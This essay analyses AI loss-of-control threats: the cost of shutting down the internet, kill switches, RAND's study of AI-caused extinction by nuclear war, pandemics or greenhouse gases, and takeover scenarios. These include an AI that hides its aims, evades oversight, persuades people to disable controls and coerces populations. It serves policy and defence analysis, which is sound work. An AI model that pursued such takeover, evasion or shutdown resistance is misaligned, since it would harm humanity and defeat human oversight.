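Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* quotes Russell as saying that people "cannot shut down the internet" because supply chains would collapse. In the longer quotation Russell asks whether people are willing to pay the price, which is a better way to put it. Let K be the sure loss from a shutdown, L the loss if the AI does its worst, and p the probability that it will do so if nobody stops it. If a shutdown is certain to work, people should go ahead when

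K < p × L.

Suppose, for illustration, that shutting down the internet would kill 2 million people and that the AI might kill all 8 billion. The expected deaths are equal when p, the probability that the AI kills everyone, is 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000. On these numbers, people should shut down the internet even if they are fairly confident that the AI will not kill them.

The threshold is higher if the losses are measured in money. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the cost of a scenario in which AI permanently disempowers people, most likely by killing them all, at about $543.5 trillion. By that estimate, a $20 trillion shutdown would be worthwhile only if p were above 3.7 per cent. But $543.5 trillion is less than $70,000 for each person alive, which is surely too little.

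The answer changes if the AI threatens something smaller. If the worst it would do is cause another air traffic control failure that killed 10,000 people, a shutdown would kill 200 times as many people as it could save. An AI that kept the harm from each act well below the harm from a shutdown might therefore never give people enough reason to stop it, even if they were gradually losing control for good. How many deaths they should accept to prevent that depends on how bad they think permanent disempowerment is. Someone who considers it a tenth as bad as extinction would accept the 2 million deaths from a shutdown if the probability of disempowerment were above 0.25 per cent.

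A shutdown might also fail, as Vermeer's paper makes clear. If it works with probability w, the condition becomes

K < w × p × L.

With an even chance of success, the threshold for preventing extinction doubles to one in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent. Suppose officials wait a year. The economy comes to depend more heavily on AI and the networks it uses, so a shutdown would kill 40 million people instead of 2 million. The AI has also spread, which cuts the chance of success from 50 to 10 per cent. The threshold is now 5 per cent, a hundred times higher. Officials who think p is 1 per cent should have acted at the start of the year but should not act at the end, even though the AI is no less dangerous.

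Waiting can still be worthwhile if it gives people time to find out whether the AI is dangerous. Suppose that p is 1 per cent, that the AI does nothing irreversible for a year, and that by then everyone will know the truth. Acting at once leads to

2 million + 0.01 × 0.5 × 8 billion = 42 million

expected deaths. Officials who wait will shut down only if the AI turns out to be dangerous, so they have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a needless disaster. But if it is dangerous, they will have to use the costlier and less reliable shutdown, and the expected number of deaths is

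0.01 × (40 million + 0.9 × 8 billion), or about 72 million.

If a shutdown had remained as reliable as it was at the start, and no more harmful, waiting would have led to about 40 million expected deaths, slightly fewer than acting at once. Whether officials should wait for better evidence therefore depends on how quickly they are losing the ability to act on it.

These calculations make drastic action look easier to justify than it is. Nobody can measure a probability of one in 2,000 for an event that has never happened, and a government that shut down the internet whenever someone argued for a risk of that size might do so every year. An enemy could also fake the evidence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* therefore reserves the most drastic measures for cases with extremely high-confidence verification and approval at the highest political level. It acknowledges that such verification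 may not come quickly, and in the example, officials who insisted on it would miss the period when a shutdown would do more good than harm. They would also know that a shutdown would certainly kill people and that, if it worked, they might never be able to prove it had been necessary.

Matching each measure to the strength of the evidence would partly solve this problem. Isolating one data centre causes little disruption, so a weak suspicion is enough to justify it, and taking such steps early may prevent the spread that would make a global shutdown necessary. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes a similar rule, in which governments use a class of measures once the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage those measures would do. For a system that might kill everyone, though, the rule has to include expected damage as well as damage already done, because otherwise a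 system that was quietly preparing would never trigger it.

### What preparation would change

Preparation can make a shutdown less harmful and more likely to succeed. If it reduced deaths by the end of the year from 40 million to 4 million, and raised the chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent, the threshold would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.17 per cent, or one in 600. Officials who put the risk at 1 per cent could then justify a shutdown.

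Food is probably the easiest place to start preparing for a shutdown, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though no state has acted on their work. States also need plans for supplying medicines and electricity. Leaders who know that people will still have food and electricity are more likely to order a shutdown when they need one. That might even deter an AI from attempting a takeover, since it could rely less on people being unwilling to accept the losses from a shutdown.

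The backups must be independent of the system that people are shutting down. A hospital that replaces one AI service with another gains nothing if both run on the same network. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress human skills, because the right to take a job back from an AI is little use if nobody remembers how to do the job. The RAND players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. In one run they also asked for a secure way to communicate, since the rogue agents would probably have compromised the ordinary channels.

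Governments can decide in advance who may order which emergency measures. For accidents in which automated systems interact too fast for people to follow, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. If a breaker fails, it should disconnect the systems by default. A false alarm is tolerable when the interruption is short and local, but automatic triggers are mostly unsuitable for shutting down a country's electricity. People should make that decision through an agreed series of steps, with higher officials authorising the more harmful ones.

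Much of this requires cooperation from other countries and private companies. Smith and colleagues found that players in all four runs wanted to set up a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI before any crisis. The players also needed help from the companies that make and operate robots, vehicles and control systems, some of which are abroad. Vermeer expects such planning to make coordinated local and national measures possible, which would do less damage than one country acting against the whole world's networks.

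Engineers could also make some switches very hard for an AI to bypass. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* suggests keeping a physical shutdown for large power plants under human control, and designing robots to stop working unless they regularly receive authorisation from human-controlled systems. The reasoning is that even a very intelligent system cannot break mathematical and physical laws. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, make the same point in arguing against the assumption that a superintelligence would be almost omnipotent. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also stop a rogue state or a company that used one to seize power. But an AI that cannot bypass these controls may still persuade someone to disable them, so they would make a takeover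 harder without ruling it out.

Barnett thinks governments should act well before a dangerous model exists, because it may become too late to restrain AI without anyone realising. For now, they could track most AI chips, which are concentrated in relatively few large data centres. Once a dangerous model existed, they would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it. Better methods cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 GPUs to train today would therefore take about 11,000 in two years at the slowest rate, and fewer than 30 at the fastest.

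## Whether weapons or disease could kill everyone

An AI that people cannot shut down may still be unable to kill all of them. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether it could. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began as sceptics, with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to refute this hypothesis by examining nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet. A catastrophe that ended civilization but left survivors would not refute it.

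The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, without considering whether it would try. Their answer can therefore rule out a method whatever an AI's motives, but it cannot give a probability of extinction. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but three failed attempts to construct one would not confirm it, because the team might have missed a method.

### Nuclear weapons

The hypothesis held up best for nuclear war. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, the team considered three ways an AI might cause a nuclear war: governments might give it a role in launch decisions, it might deceive the people making those decisions, or it might gain control of the weapons without permission. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

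They assume the AI could use every warhead in the world. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the total at 12,187 in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. To kill 8 billion people directly, each warhead would have to kill about 656,000 on average, but billions live in villages and small towns. Vermeer and colleagues also concluded that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland with fallout.

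That leaves nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. The team judged that even an AI that chose its targets to produce the most smoke would produce less than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. The gap may be very large, since climate modellers have estimated the asteroid's soot at about 15 billion tonnes, and a well-known simulation of a US-Russia war uses 150 million, a hundredth as much.

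Estimates of famine are more informative than the comparison with the asteroid, because nobody knows how much soot people could survive. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, which would still leave up to 3 billion alive. Reisner and colleagues, who modelled a smaller war, expect less soot and milder effects.

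This disagreement has lasted since the 1980s. Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers largely agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether so much would get that high. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross thinks institutional interests have shaped the debate. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

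The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found large uncertainties at every step from the explosions to the effects on society, and did not assess fallout. The largest war it proposes for future modelling involves 2,000 warheads, because it assumes states would fight for military reasons. An AI trying to cause human extinction would have no reason to stop at 2,000. But six times as many warheads would not necessarily cause six times the cooling, since the cooling may level off once the smoke is thick enough.

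Even severe cooling would not affect every region equally. Some research cited in *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* suggests that island nations in the Southern Hemisphere, such as New Zealand, might suffer less than the northern continents. RAND's nuclear finding therefore seems sound for today's arsenals. However, the team considered only extinction, not whether the survivors could rebuild, so a nuclear war might still end in irreversible collapse.

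### Disease

The pandemic case begins with simple arithmetic. If a disease infected all 8 billion people and killed 99.99 per cent of them, the survivors would number

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000.

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 alive, a disease would have to spare no more than one person in 2 million.

This arithmetic leaves out where the survivors would be. If survival were random, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, and nine in ten villages of 1,000 people would have none. Those left would have to find each other and learn to feed themselves. People who escaped infection would be much better placed, because whole communities would survive together and keep their farms. A disease that killed everyone it reached but missed one person in 1,000 would leave 8 million people alive, many of them in such communities.

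No natural disease has come close to killing everyone. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. Epidemics after Europeans arrived in the Americas killed, by one estimate, 90 per cent of the indigenous population, but did not wipe it out. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction.

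Vermeer and colleagues think that a deliberately engineered pandemic could come much closer to killing everyone. Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat in Scientific American, but in the study the team could not determine whether extinction was likely, and could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, so an AI would have to take further action to reach them. Better disease surveillance would give more communities time to isolate, and Vermeer recommends it whatever one thinks of AI.

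The team judges that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down as the workers who run power stations and data centres died. The AI might then stop working before it could reach the survivors. This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI could kill everyone by starting a pandemic, but it applies only if the AI still needs people to keep it running.

Other experts differ widely on the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics, whoever might cause them. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review cites one paper that rates this as extremely unlikely, though possible, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over the coming century. Thorstad has criticised Ord's figure as too high. Both judgements are largely guesswork because there is so little evidence.

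An AI could use more than one method. RAND's team points out that a less lethal disease could still threaten extinction if nuclear attacks followed it, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds a combination of causes more plausible than any single one, but still regards total extinction as "a very high bar".

The survival rates for a disease and a nuclear famine can't simply be multiplied, because the two risks are not independent. If the disease spared one person in 10,000 and the famine three in eight, multiplying would give 300,000 survivors. The actual number could be higher, since a remote southern island might escape both the infection and the worst of the cooling, or lower if an intelligent attacker targeted whoever was left.

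### The four capabilities, and what a shutdown would remove

Vermeer and colleagues identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction, and concluded that it would fail without any one of them:

1. the aim of causing human extinction;
2. control of the key physical systems behind the threat, such as weapons or factories;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
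4. the ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it.

The aim does not have to be the system's final goal. In *AI 2027*, the victorious AI kills people because they occupy land it wants. But an AI that only wanted to stop people from interfering would have much less reason to pursue a few thousand island survivors who could not threaten it. Extinction is also conceivable without the aim. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a system that is indifferent to human survival and changes the environment on a large scale for reasons of its own. RAND's claim that extinction requires intent applies to the three cases it studied, not to side effects of this kind.

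Current systems lack at least some of these capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as reported in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), judged that today's systems could not cause a loss of control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That judgement came before the breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents showed more skill at evasion than their developers had prepared for. Breaking into a company's servers is still very far from controlling physical systems that could threaten humanity.

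Surviving without people is probably the hardest of the four. An AI would need machines that could repair power stations, replace worn-out chips and repair one another. In separate work on robotics, RAND warns that a software update could one day make millions of robots already in use serve a hostile AI. This could give an AI the ability to act in the physical world fairly suddenly. But keeping an industrial economy going is a much larger task, and a robot that can move boxes in a warehouse may be no use in a chip factory.

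A complete shutdown would immediately end an AI's control of physical systems and its ability to persuade people or conceal anything from them. Its aim might remain in the stored weights, but it would do no harm unless someone ran them again. Whether the AI could do without people would no longer matter after a shutdown, but it matters a great deal before one, because people could stop an AI that depends on their labour by refusing to maintain it, if enough of them knew what was happening and acted together.

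If RAND is right that extinction would require further action against the survivors, shutting the AI down after the first attack could still prevent extinction. It would be too late to prevent a catastrophe, because a shutdown would not recall a missile or cure anyone who was already ill. The people attempting it would also have to work while their own institutions collapsed. But the possibility of preventing extinction is a reason to keep trying to stop an AI even after the worst seems to have happened.

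### The objection that control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, thinks that RAND analysed the wrong sequence of events. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects, and instead show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. In its example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people. The same ratio for 8 billion people would be about a million deaths. An AI might need to kill even fewer if it could manipulate what people believe or pay them to work for it. Once in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

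Rotterdam is a weaker precedent than it looks. A large army had already invaded the Netherlands, so the bombing was not the only reason for the surrender. The Dutch could also expect that most of them would survive the occupation. People who knew the victor intended to kill them all would have much less reason to surrender, so an AI with that aim would have to hide it. But conquerors have often ruled populations far larger than the number of people they killed, so RAND's arithmetic about survivors does not show that a takeover would be difficult.

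The Observatory also objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI should restrict itself to three methods. One reader of the reply answered that any AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory ought to name a method that works. The same reader thought the Observatory was changing the standard, since RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could cause extinction. This is a fair defence of the study. Its results are useful evidence about an AI that attacks everyone before taking over, and suggest that such an attack would probably fail to kill everyone. They are much weaker evidence about the probability of extinction given a takeover. Vermeer nevertheless uses them to argue against stopping AI development, saying that people should not give up large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This argument is weaker if an AI that caused extinction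 would usually have taken over first.

Several of RAND's obstacles would largely disappear after a takeover. A ruling AI would control the physical systems it needed, and it would have less to hide because no government could act on what it discovered. Isolation would protect communities less well, since a remote island can keep ships away until an epidemic ends but cannot hold out indefinitely against an AI with no deadline. The number of warheads could also grow over time; the world had more than 70,000 in the 1980s. Each weapon would produce the same soot and fallout as before, but an AI that could take centuries would not have to rely on a single war.

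After a takeover, an AI would still need human workers until it had machines that could maintain power stations, so it might have to keep people alive for a time, as Sable does. It could, however, order them to build their own replacements. During that period people would still have some leverage, if they understood their position and could organise without the AI finding out.

To kill everyone deliberately, an AI would also still have to want to. The Observatory itself says that extinction would follow "if desired", and having unlimited time would not by itself make an AI desire it. If a ruling AI had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of deciding to kill everyone, the probability that it would do so within 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If people also had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of regaining control for good, the probability that the killing came first would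 never rise above about half. Both calculations assume that the AI has the same chance of deciding to kill everyone each year, whatever it decided before. An AI with stable goals might instead want people dead from the start or never want it at all, and in the second case even a billion years of control would not increase the danger of deliberate extermination.

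## Whether Earth could become uninhabitable

Weapons and disease would probably leave survivors because people live almost everywhere, including on islands that are very hard to reach. Living somewhere remote would not protect people if Earth became uninhabitable, since even the most remote island shares its air with the rest of the world. An AI could make Earth uninhabitable on purpose by heating it. It could also do so even if it were indifferent to people, if its industry grew until it used up the land and water they need or made the planet too hot for them.

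Extinction would not follow immediately. People might live on in cooled shelters for as long as they had power, food and spare parts. But they could need these things for centuries, and might have to depend on an AI that had no reason to provide them.

### Heating the planet on purpose

Ordinary climate change would not make Earth uninhabitable, according to the RAND team that also studied nuclear war and disease. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that people would look for new places to live, at the poles if necessary. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, cites an estimate that burning all fossil fuels could warm the planet by 4 to 10°C. With 10°C of warming, a polar region that averages −5°C over the year today would average about 5°C, or somewhat more because the poles warm faster than the rest of the planet. Billions of people might die, but some could live there.

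Some greenhouse gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team concluded that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, would leave no refuge anywhere. The Sociable quotes the team as writing that this scenario "does present a true extinction threat" and might refute their hypothesis that AI cannot conclusively threaten extinction. But the team also found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

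The AI would have to organise chemical manufacturing on an enormous scale while hiding its intentions, the work itself and the effects on the climate. RAND's team infer that it would have to aim to cause extinction, because nobody could make chemicals on that scale by accident without other people noticing and objecting.

Hiding the production looks like the hardest part. A secret industry would have to operate on a scale comparable to the world's plastic makers, and its gases would end up in the atmosphere, which scientists in many countries measure. The oceans also warm slowly, so people would probably discover the gases before the heat became deadly everywhere, and could then close the factories. Vermeer recommends restricting such chemicals anyway, which would reduce the danger from people as well as from AI.

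All this assumes that people are still in charge. After a takeover, an AI would have little need to hide or hurry, and RAND's inference about intent would no longer hold. If nobody could stop the factories, an AI might release dangerous gases simply because cleaning them up was not worth the effort.

### Firms that use up what people need

In the best-known story of humans losing their habitat by accident, no single system causes the loss. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines software that can run a company better than its managers do. Firms that adopt it make deals faster than those that refuse, which fall behind. Eventually, mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade mainly with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a network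 that needs nothing from outside, which Critch calls the production web.

At first, people benefit. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. But the companies start paying each other in purely digital currencies, so governments cannot trace the payments. Cases under American competition law depend mainly on harm to consumers, and they are hard to bring because consumers are no worse off. Even board members can't tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen then gradually run out, because the machines don't need them.

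In one of Critch's several versions of the story, banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Some people ask officials to shut the web down. Governments find that they could do this only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, and they do not shut it down.

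All the versions end the same way because competition rewards faster production, no matter who automates first. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Likewise, shutting down one AI system or company would leave the rest of the web running. Critch would rather change the conditions of competition, which may be easier than holding back one competitor at a time.

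The story doesn't explain why companies that still serve their shareholders would let them die of thirst. People with money would pay for water, and in such a rich economy the cost of supplying everyone would be tiny. So for the story to work, the companies must at some point stop doing what their owners want. Competition could cause this. A board that insists on approving decisions makes its company slower than its rivals, just as an AI lab that slows down alone falls behind in its race. The board might therefore give up the approvals, even after a warning from the software that its decisions will then suit the board less well.

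That account plausibly explains how people could lose control, but not fully why they would die. For that to happen, the companies would have to compete so fiercely that even the small cost of keeping people alive mattered, or the owners would have to lose all their property.

Oxygen is also a poor example. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) lists coal, oil and gas resources that hold about 640,000 exajoules of energy, roughly a thousand times what the world uses in a year. Burning them all would consume about 4 per cent of the oxygen in the atmosphere, about as much as a person loses by climbing a hill 350 metres high. Farmland and fresh water are much scarcer, and an expanding industry could take them much sooner.

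### How fast industry could grow

The danger to land, water and climate depends largely on how quickly automated industry could build more of itself. This expansion would probably begin with AI directing human workers. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, and better management might triple what firms get from the same workers. If people who had lost office jobs also took up manual work and doubled the number of manual workers, output would rise roughly tenfold (2 × 3 × 2). This stage needs little new machinery, but human efficiency limits how far it can raise output.

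Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots. The time factories take to produce their own value gives a rough estimate of how fast robots could multiply. In 2022, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce about $2.6 trillion of value. If all that value had gone into more buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. With very capable AI in charge, one year seems possible. The estimate is crude because factories also depend on mines, roads and power stations, which would have to double too.

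Growth might then accelerate, since manufacturers usually get better with practice. Suppose the cost of a robot halves with every three doublings in the number of robots, which is about what one would expect from the economy as a whole. The doubling time would also halve, so the first three doublings would take three years and the next three a year and a half.

In a final stage, very small machines might double their numbers in weeks or days. Rats can do so in about six weeks and fruit flies in a few days, so physics permits something with a brain to reproduce that fast. But an economy also includes things these animals can't build, such as power stations, so copying a whole economy may take much longer.

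Doubling the number of robots also doesn't double the world's industry if robots are only a small part of it. If automated factories started with a thousandth of the world's energy use, their energy use would have to double about ten times to match today's total. The calculations below start from that total, so they assume either that robots have already reached this scale or that an AI has taken over existing industry.

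### The waste-heat calculation

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use turns into heat in the end. Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. Extra heat therefore raises the temperature until outgoing and incoming energy balance again. If S is the sunlight that Earth absorbs and H is the waste heat, a simple estimate of the new average temperature is

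T(new) = T(now) × (1 + H/S)^(1/4),

with temperatures in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. Today's average is about 288 kelvins, or 15°C.

Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy. Waste heat would reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight at 1,220 terawatts, which is 61 times today's energy use, or about six doublings, since 2⁶ is 64. Six doublings would take 180 years if energy use doubles every 30 years, as it roughly has in recent decades, but only six years if it doubles every year.

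The formula gives only 0.7°C of warming for 1 per cent more heat. The real figure might be nearer 2°C, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. That would be a serious problem but would not make Earth uninhabitable. The table shows how many further doublings would make it uninhabitable.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming by the formula | Likely consequence | Doublings from today | Years, doubling every 30 years | Years, doubling every year |
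|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7°C | Serious climate change, once water vapour adds to it | 6 | 180 | 6 |
| 9% | 6°C | Possible collapse of ecosystems worldwide | 9 | 270 | 9 |
| 18% | 12°C | Heat makes large regions unlivable | 10 | 300 | 10 |
| 72% | 42°C | Earth begins to lose its oceans to space | 12 | 360 | 12 |
| 181% | 85°C | The average temperature reaches 100°C | 13.4 | 400 | 13 |

People would be in mortal danger well before conditions reached those in the later rows. Naudé notes that a person dies after about six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. Wet-bulb temperature is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth, and at 35°C sweating no longer cools the body.

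Only seven or eight doublings separate a problem like today's climate change from boiling water, which is less than eight years with annual doubling. Making the machines ten times more efficient would delay each row by only 3.3 doublings. The temperature would give little warning, since three years before waste heat reached 1 per cent, it would be an eighth of 1 per cent and would warm the planet by less than 0.1°C.

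Today's AI is nowhere near this scale. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, which is less than half a millionth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. If data centres kept growing by 15 per cent a year, their heat alone would take about 67 years to reach 1 per cent.

One much shorter deadline comes from confusing waste heat with greenhouse warming. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, give humanity 6.5 years before it crosses a critical threshold. They take the heat needed to warm the climate by another 0.3°C, to 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level, and divide it by the heat that Earth now gains each year. The division is correct, but Earth gains that heat mainly because greenhouse gases trap it, as they acknowledge. The electricity that data centres use each year equals about 1/12,500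 of that heat. On its own, it would take about 80,000 years to warm the climate by 0.3°C, even if none of the heat escaped into space. A rise of 1.5°C would also leave almost the whole planet habitable.

### The forecast of 26 years

Steady growth in energy use at ordinary rates would leave people a lot of time. At 1 per cent a year, energy use doubles about every 70 years, and Earth's average temperature would reach boiling point in a little over 900 years. Naudé uses a historical rate of 2.3 per cent and gets about 414 years.

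Naudé also works out what would happen if a superintelligence raised economic growth to 35 per cent a year, and concludes that the oceans would boil about 26 years after its invention. The calculation starts from 18 terawatts and requires another 220,165 terawatts of heat. With continuous growth at a rate r, the time needed is

t = ln(220,165 / 18) / r = 9.41 / r.

Naudé assumes a correlation of 0.9 between economic growth and energy growth, and multiplies 35 per cent by 0.9. The product is 31.5 per cent, but Naudé writes 35 and so gets 26 years, although a rate of 35 per cent actually gives closer to 27. The correct rate gives about 30 years, a figure that also appears elsewhere in the paper.

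Multiplying a growth rate by a correlation is a mistake in any case, because a correlation of 0.9 means that two quantities move together closely, not that one grows nine tenths as fast as the other. Energy use could grow at half the rate of the economy and still correlate with it almost perfectly. If the economy grew by 35 per cent a year and energy use grew at half that rate, the oceans would take about 54 years to boil.

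Using boiling point as the limit sets the deadline too late, as Naudé recognises, since people would die long before Earth reached it. With a limit of 12°C of warming and growth of 31.5 per cent, the time falls from 30 years to between 22 and 23. The largest assumption, which Naudé does not derive, is that growth of 35 per cent begins as soon as the superintelligence exists and continues for decades. The forecast usefully illustrates what such growth would do, but it provides almost no evidence about how probable that growth is.

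Nachtrieb and Smith call the same boiling threshold the Kelvin limit. With today's average temperature as the starting point, their formula puts it about 310 years away if world energy use grows by 3 per cent a year, and 62 years away at 15 per cent. AI's electricity use is growing at the higher rate, but they estimate that it made up only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. If only today's data centres grew at 15 per cent and everything else stayed the same, the limit would be about a century away.

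### What could stop the heat

If such an industry ran on coal, oil and gas and doubled every year, it would exhaust the resources that Nachtrieb and Smith list after about nine and a half doublings. At that point it could just about produce enough waste heat for 6°C of warming, and its carbon dioxide would add a good deal more. Boiling the oceans would take something like nuclear fusion on a vast scale. There would be enough fuel, since the deuterium in seawater, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use, holds more than 20 million times as much energy as all other non-renewable resources together, but someone would still have to build the reactors.

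Solar power, the obvious alternative, adds much less heat. The ground under a solar panel would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway, and that energy becomes heat whether or not it passes through a machine. The only new heat comes from light that would have been reflected into space. Earth as a whole reflects about 30 per cent of sunlight, so perfectly efficient panels would add at most about 30 per cent as much heat as fusion plants of the same output. Panels over a dark sea would add very little heat, while real panels on bright desert sand would add considerably more.

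But solar power takes up land. If each square metre of ground receives 200 watts of sunlight on average, counting nights and clouds, and panels turn a fifth of it into electricity, producing 1,220 terawatts would take about 30 million square kilometres. That is roughly the area of Africa and a fifth of all land. Another two and a third doublings would cover the rest. With annual doubling, people could lose all their land about eight years after the start, before the planet became too hot for them. An AI might put panels at sea instead, but only if it had some reason to prefer the extra work. The victorious AI in *AI 2027* kills people over land rather than heat, and on these numbers a conflict over land seems more realistic.

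Industry could also move off Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that our planet intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an AI seeking more energy could get far more of it in space. Machines there would also radiate their heat away without warming Earth. Zhu and Zhu doubt that moving data centres into orbit would help much, because machines are hard to cool in a vacuum and expensive to launch. Their objection is fair for today's proposals but weaker for an industry that could build its machines from material already in space.

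An AI that eventually left Earth could still make it uninhabitable. It would probably have to build a large industry on Earth first, and the damage might happen during those years. If it later surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it could block Earth's sunlight and freeze the planet, even though leaving a gap for Earth would lose it almost no energy.

A lack of materials could slow growth. To double each year, an economy must also double its mines, smelters and power lines, and it can grow only as fast as the slowest of these. If one essential industry could double only every three years, six doublings would take 18 years instead of six. In the past, shortages have rarely stopped growth for long, because people found substitutes or mined deeper deposits. An AI could presumably do the same, but nobody has tried it at close to this speed.

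The AI could also keep Earth cool by reflecting more sunlight back into space, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. Reflecting about 1 per cent more would cancel waste heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, which is a small task compared with multiplying the world's industry by 61. Waste heat is therefore mainly a danger from an AI indifferent to the climate. The need to keep its own computers cool might not make such an AI act in time, because computers can work at temperatures that would kill people.

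### When a shutdown would come too late

Waste heat is the easiest of these dangers to reverse, because it stops when the machines stop and the planet then starts to cool. The oceans would also delay the warming. Zhu and Zhu estimate that warming the climate by 1°C takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules. If industry doubled every year, then by the time it was producing heat fast enough to eventually warm the planet by 12°C, it would have released only enough to warm it by about 2°C. Land warms faster than the sea, and places near the machines would be hotter still, but a shutdown at that point could probably save most of the habitat. The delay from the oceans might give people an extra two or three years.

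If the AI used long-lived greenhouse gases, preventing the warming would require shutting it down much earlier, before it released them. Once released, the gases would go on heating the planet for centuries, even if the AI were shut down. Survivors might be able to cool Earth by reflecting sunlight, but they would have to keep doing so for as long as the gases lasted, probably without much of the industry they had just switched off. If RAND is right about the quantity, the last useful moment for a shutdown could come before people felt much change in the weather.

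Land is somewhere in between. People could clear away panels and factories, but soil that machines had stripped or poisoned might take generations to recover, and people would need to eat in the meantime. How much land they could lose and still feed themselves depends on how many of them are left and whether they have stored food. A few fertile valleys might support a small population, but 8 billion people could starve long before the machines had covered every field.

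In Critch's story, the political deadline comes before any of these. People come to depend on the production web for food and water while both are still plentiful. A shutdown would do the most good at that point, but the case for it looks weakest because it would hurt people immediately, while the harm from leaving the web on is still years away.

Annual doubling makes this worse. Suppose machines double the land they occupy every year, and people need two years to agree on a shutdown and carry it out. If people start when the machines hold a quarter of the land, the machines will hold all of it by the time the shutdown is complete. To keep half, people would have to start when the machines hold an eighth, and most people might not have seen one of the new factories by then.

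## Whether a victorious AI would leave people alive

An AI that had taken over could probably kill everyone eventually, but it might choose not to. Sienicki and Sienicki ask anyone who predicts extinction to show why intervention, biological survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail. Even if the first three failed after a takeover, the AI could still preserve people, so the probabilities of takeover and extinction should be estimated separately.

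### Why indifference could be enough

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) considers an AI that does not care about people at all. Living things store energy, and such an AI would collect it whenever the energy was worth more than the effort. It could use both the biosphere and the Sun, and if it enclosed the Sun, Earth would freeze anyway. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real rival. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent that.

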